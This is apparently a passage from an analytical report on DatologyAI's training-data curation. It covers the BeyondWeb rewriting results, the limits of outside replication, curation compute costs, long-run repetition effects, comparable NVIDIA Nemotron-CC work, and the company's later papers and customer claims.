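DatologyAI studied rewriting separately in its August 2025 paper, which introduced BeyondWeb, a method that rewords good web documents in many formats and styles. The company compared it with plain RedPajama and with three other kinds of synthetic text. The first was Cosmopedia, a public collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a language model wrote from prompts. For the second, the company had a model reword RedPajama documents as questions and answers. The third was Nemotron-Synth, the best part of the synthetic text in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset. In each synthetic mixture, 40% of the training tokens were synthetic and the other 60% came from RedPajama.

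The 1B model trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the 3B and 8B models on 180 billion. The scores are averages of 0-shot and 5-shot accuracy on 14 of the 15 tests from 2024, without LAMBADA:

| Training data | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Question-and-answer rewording | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-Synth | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
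| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

For the 8B model, the speedup was 2.7x over Nemotron-Synth and 7.7x over RedPajama. The 7.7x figure happens to match the headline result from 2024, but it comes from a different model and a different average.

Nemotron-Synth is the hardest of these baselines to beat. Cosmopedia has only 27 billion tokens, so the 1B model went through it about 15 times during training. The question-and-answer text came from ordinary RedPajama documents, while BeyondWeb started from a high-quality subset of DCLM. BeyondWeb beat Nemotron-Synth by 2.0 to 3.1 points, with no clear trend as the models grew.

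The results also suggest that rewriting could plausibly account for much of DAIT's lead over DCLM in 2024. At 3B parameters, BeyondWeb beat RedPajama by 7.3 points, even though 60% of BeyondWeb's mixture was RedPajama. In 2024, the entire curation process had gained 7.9 points on a similar model, averaged across the 0-shot and 5-shot results. The two gains are not strictly comparable because BeyondWeb was a newer method with better source text.

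The company also tested whether synthetic data helps only by passing on what a larger model has learned. In a set of small experiments, it trained 1B models on 20 billion tokens. Two passes over 10 billion tokens of good web text gave 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with summaries of the same text gave 46.7%, and replacing it with BeyondWeb text gave 50.4%. The company concludes that synthetic data is "not just knowledge distillation", but this doesn't follow, because the BeyondWeb text could pass on more of the rewriting model's knowledge than a summary does.

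A comparison of four rewriting models is more convincing. The one with the lowest benchmark scores, OLMo-2-7B, produced the best training data, and all four datasets gave results within about a point of each other. If the benefit came mainly from the rewriting models' own knowledge, the more capable models should have produced better data. But all four may have contained far more knowledge than a 1B model could learn from 20 billion tokens, in which case the differences between them would hardly matter. The company admits that in a related experiment, a model that wrote continuations of web documents may have added knowledge of its own.

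The BeyondWeb comparison does not include a model trained on unmodified DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, although the documents reworded for BeyondWeb came from DCLM. In the 2024 experiments, DCLM beat RedPajama by about 4 points, so a model trained on unmodified DCLM would probably have closed more than half of BeyondWeb's 7-point lead over RedPajama.

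## How far have outsiders been able to check the results?

Outsiders can rebuild most of the baselines in the 2024 posts, but they can't rebuild or test the curated data. CommonPool, RedPajama and DCLM are public. DatologyAI trained its models with open-source software (OpenCLIP for image-text data and a modified version of LLM Foundry for text) and published the main settings. A well-funded lab could therefore train a 2.7B model on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama and see whether it scores about 52.0%. The match wouldn't be exact, because public datasets lose data over time. When Ghosh and colleagues tried to download a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs in September 2024, they could get only 79% of it, and RedPajama no longer includes its books.

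Outsiders can't directly check the curated side of each comparison, because DatologyAI doesn't appear to have released the 2024 datasets, models, curation code or full recipes. As of September 2026, the company's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, listed three models and two sets of test questions for vision-language models, none of them from the 2024 experiments.

An outsider could try to build a similar pipeline from the published descriptions. But the posts don't break down the gain by method, so if the outsider got a smaller gain, nobody could tell whether DatologyAI's figure was wrong or the imitation had a worse filter. In practice, outsiders can neither confirm nor refute the 2024 speedups.

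In their paper for CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, Ghosh and colleagues cite DatologyAI's 2024 image-text post for the idea that classification and retrieval need different curation, and complain that the company's researchers "do not disclose details of their methods". They built an open alternative. They labelled the objects in 128 million images and had a model write new captions that mention those objects. During training, their software draws 20,480 image-caption pairs at a time and keeps the 4,096 that best suit the task.

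Because they tested captions and batch selection separately, their results offer the kind of breakdown that DatologyAI's posts lack. These are the scores for a ViT-B/32 trained on 128 million samples:

| Training data | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Original captions, random batches | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Original captions, selected batches | 16.4% | 30.7% |
| New captions, random batches | 32.6% | 33.0% |
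| New captions, selected batches | 41.6% | 35.5% |

As in DatologyAI's results, curation helps retrieval much more than classification. New captions account for most of the retrieval gain, which suggests that they also mattered a lot in DatologyAI's retrieval recipe. But these runs were a fortieth as long as DatologyAI's longest comparison, and the method is different. In runs of 1.28 billion samples, batch selection gave speedups of 3.2x and 2x over random sampling, far below DatologyAI's 13.2x and 43.3x over raw data. However, batch selection is a single technique, while DatologyAI combined several.

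### The released CLIP models

In June 2025 the company released the weights of two CLIP ViT-B/32 models, one tuned for classification and one for retrieval. Anyone can download the classification model and check whether it scores 76.91% on ImageNet. The published score is probably right, because a false one would be easy to expose.

Outsiders can't tell from the weights why the model scores well. DatologyAI attributes the training data to a "proprietary curation pipeline" in its model card, and without that data nobody can repeat the training or measure the speedup. The weights also provide little evidence about the 2024 results, because the company changed the pipeline, the data pool and the training budget before training this model.

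There seems to be no published outside evaluation of either model, although a small one could be easy to miss. Few people appear to use the classification model. In September 2026, Hugging Face showed 13 recent downloads for it and about 1,200 for the retrieval model.

### What does the curation cost?

In its shorter text post for customers, DatologyAI promises to reduce the "time and cost required to reach baseline accuracy by 86.9%". That figure leaves out the compute used for curation, an amount the company hasn't published.

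A rough calculation shows why this matters. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and running one takes about 2. Suppose the company embedded the 540-billion-token pool with a model of 0.1 billion parameters, then had an 8B model read 60 billion tokens and write 60 billion in their place. The model sizes and the amount of rewriting are assumptions for illustration, not DatologyAI's figures:

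| Step | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Train a 2.7B model on 180 billion RedPajama tokens | 2.9 × 10^21 |
| Train it on 23 billion curated tokens instead | 0.4 × 10^21 |
| Embed the 540-billion-token pool | 0.1 × 10^21 |
| Read and rewrite 60 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^21 |

The last three steps add up to 2.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the saving on a single training run would be about 17%, not 87%.

This example is unfavorable to the company because it counts all the work of making a 180-billion-token dataset against one short training run. A customer who only wanted to match the baseline could make a dataset of 23 billion tokens. If a third of it were rewritten text, the saving would be about 75%, even after embedding the whole pool. The true figure depends mostly on how much text the company rewrites and how large the rewriting model is.

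Reusing the data brings the cost down. If ten training runs shared the 180-billion-token dataset in the example, the saving would rise to about 80%. Curation also costs the same when a customer trains a larger model on the same data, so it becomes a smaller share of the total cost.

NVIDIA's published figures show the same effect at a larger scale. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a 12B model to write almost 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic text from web pages. By the rule above, writing that text took about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. That is nearly as much compute as training an 8B model on 1 trillion tokens, as NVIDIA did in its main comparisons, but only about 6% of the compute for the 8B model it trained on 15 trillion tokens. Reading the source pages took additional compute, which neither comparison includes.

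DatologyAI argues in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) that cheaper deployment can also repay the cost of curation, because curation is paid for once and the savings recur with every answer the model generates. The paper studies vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. A 4B model trained on curated data used 0.41 trillion FLOPs per correct answer, compared with 0.96 trillion for the same model trained on the original data. The curated model was more accurate and gave shorter answers.

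The 2024 text tests didn't measure the length of answers, so the deployment saving in those tests comes from using a smaller model. Replacing a 2.7B model with a 1.3B one saves about 2.8 billion FLOPs per token. At that rate, the smaller model would save as much compute as the curation in the example used after about 0.7 trillion tokens. A popular public model can process that many tokens in weeks, but a company's internal tool might never reach that total.

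### Would the advantage last in longer training?

DatologyAI's largest 2024 training run on curated text used 180 billion tokens with almost no repetition, and its post did not cover training on repeated text. But a customer training a large model would soon have to repeat the curated text. If DatologyAI kept a third of the 774 billion tokens in deduplicated RedPajama, the resulting dataset would have about 258 billion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 58 passes through a dataset of that size.

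Strict filtering can produce worse models in long training runs. Goyal and colleagues studied this for CLIP models in 2024. According to *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025), they found that training for 640 million samples gave a worse model with a filtered dataset than with an unfiltered one ten times as large. Goyal's team concluded that people with more compute should filter less strictly. DatologyAI's Hugging Face page lists the Goyal paper among the work of Pratyush Maini, who also worked on both 2024 posts. DatologyAI cited this research but kept its recipes fixed instead of following it.

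In DatologyAI's image-text experiments, the problem did not appear within the range tested. The retrieval model was still well ahead of the raw-data baseline after 25 passes through the curated data. Ghosh and colleagues also found that their method's advantage shrank only slightly when it could show a pair up to 50 times, compared with 10 times under random sampling.

For text, the best evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who compared DCLM with RefinedWeb, the dataset it was filtered from, which is ten times as large. They trained a 12.6B model on 252 billion tokens in total, varying how often the text repeated. With one pass through DCLM text, the model scored 0.550 on a normalised average of 22 tests. With ten passes through a tenth as much text, it scored 0.489. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameter values, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. With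 that adjustment, ten passes through DCLM text beat one pass through RefinedWeb at every compute budget they tried.

A model can probably train on good filtered text about ten times and still do better than it would with a larger, less filtered dataset. For the 258 billion tokens in the example, that would allow about 2.6 trillion tokens of training, far short of 15 trillion. Fang and colleagues expect that repeating the less filtered dataset a few times would work better when data is much scarcer than compute. Rewriting the text can extend a good dataset further by producing new wording, but the 2024 experiments didn't test how far.

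This research may not be entirely independent of DatologyAI either. Fang did the work at Apple and Stanford, but a DatologyAI paper from February 2026 lists an Alex Fang among its contributors, so he has probably joined the company since.

DatologyAI's own text results show no sign that the advantage fades with scale. DAIT was level with DCLM in the smallest experiment and 4.4 points ahead in the largest. But the largest model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so applying these results to a model a hundred times that size would be a large extrapolation.

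### Has anyone else had similar results?

Nemotron-CC is the strongest outside support for the general approach. Su and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, scored web pages with three quality classifiers and then had a language model rewrite many of them. The model turned good pages into question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts, and rewrote poor pages in the style of Wikipedia to remove noise.

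NVIDIA tested a high-quality selection of its data on 8B models trained for 1 trillion tokens. Models trained with this selection averaged 60.1% on ten tests, compared with 57.0% for DCLM and 53.2% for FineWeb-Edu. DatologyAI's suite includes all ten tests, and NVIDIA's 3.1-point lead over DCLM is not far from DatologyAI's 4.4-point lead. NVIDIA's lead might have been larger if the datasets being compared had made up all of the training data, but 27% of it was the same in every run.

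NVIDIA released the dataset, the classifiers and a version of the code, and it tested several of the steps separately. It sells chips for training models, but it has no obvious interest in making DatologyAI's numbers look right. The two efforts are not fully independent, since NVIDIA took its Wikipedia-style prompt from Maini's earlier paper on rephrasing.

NVIDIA's results make a lead of several points over DCLM quite believable. They don't replicate DatologyAI's 7.7x or 3.4x speedups, because NVIDIA used different data and larger models and compared accuracy after the same amount of training. They also show that buyers have a stronger free alternative than DCLM.

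### DatologyAI's later experiments

DatologyAI has also published new evidence of its own in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues, 2026). The company trained 3B models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. The baseline was random samples from DCLM and FineWeb2, a filtered multilingual dataset, so curation had to improve on data that was already good. Curating only the English half raised scores in the other language by a relative average of 3.9%, and curating both halves raised them by 16.9%.

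The paper's larger claim, that its models need 4 to 10 times less training compute than strong public ones, is less convincing. One example compares DatologyAI's 3B model, trained on 1 trillion tokens, with Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B, trained on 28 trillion. The DatologyAI model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. But developers often train small models for far longer than is efficient because small models cost less to run. Some of the tenfold gap therefore reflects Liquid AI's choice to build a smaller model rather than the quality of its data.

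*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a better experiment. DatologyAI trained models of three sizes on a public collection of pictures and questions, with and without its curation, using the same number of tokens and three random seeds. At 2B parameters, curation raised the average score on 20 benchmarks by 11.7 points.

The company also separated the benchmarks that had guided its curation from those that had not, which it didn't do in 2024. Scores rose by 15.4 points on the 11 benchmarks that had guided it and by 7.2 points on the other nine, all of which improved. Much of the difference came from four tests of locating things in a picture. Without those, the gain on the first group was 4.8 points. The gains on the other nine are good evidence that the company can improve models on tests it did not aim at. However, the experiment used a different kind of model and a later pipeline,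 so it can't show how much fitting the curation to the benchmarks raised the 2024 text scores.

All of this work still comes from the company that sells the product, and it hasn't released the curated data behind either paper.

### Customers

The most ambitious use of DatologyAI's data so far is Trinity Large, a language model from the start-up Arcee. The model has about 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token, and Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens curated by DatologyAI. According to DatologyAI's website, a team of about ten people built a model that competes with those from much larger teams, and it served 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months on OpenRouter.

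Trinity Large shows that DatologyAI can supply data for a very large training run, with nearly a hundred times as many tokens as its largest curated dataset from 2024. Arcee's model design and training methods also affect the result, so finding out how much the curation helped would take a second Trinity trained on other data, which would be very expensive.

The website also describes results from Thomson Reuters, which continued training an existing model on 100 billion tokens that included its own legal documents. DatologyAI reports gains of 5% on a legal benchmark and 2.5% on general tests. Jonathan Schwarz, head of research at Thomson Reuters, says on the website that the improvements extended to the company's private legal tests. This is useful evidence because DatologyAI could not easily have tuned its curation to tests it didn't have. But extra training on legal text would probably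 improve a model's legal scores even without careful curation, and the website's summary doesn't separate that effect from the effect of curation.

Arcee and Thomson Reuters know more about the product than any outside reader, and as customers, both had reason to examine it closely. They are also business partners of DatologyAI, and DatologyAI chose which of their results and comments to publish.
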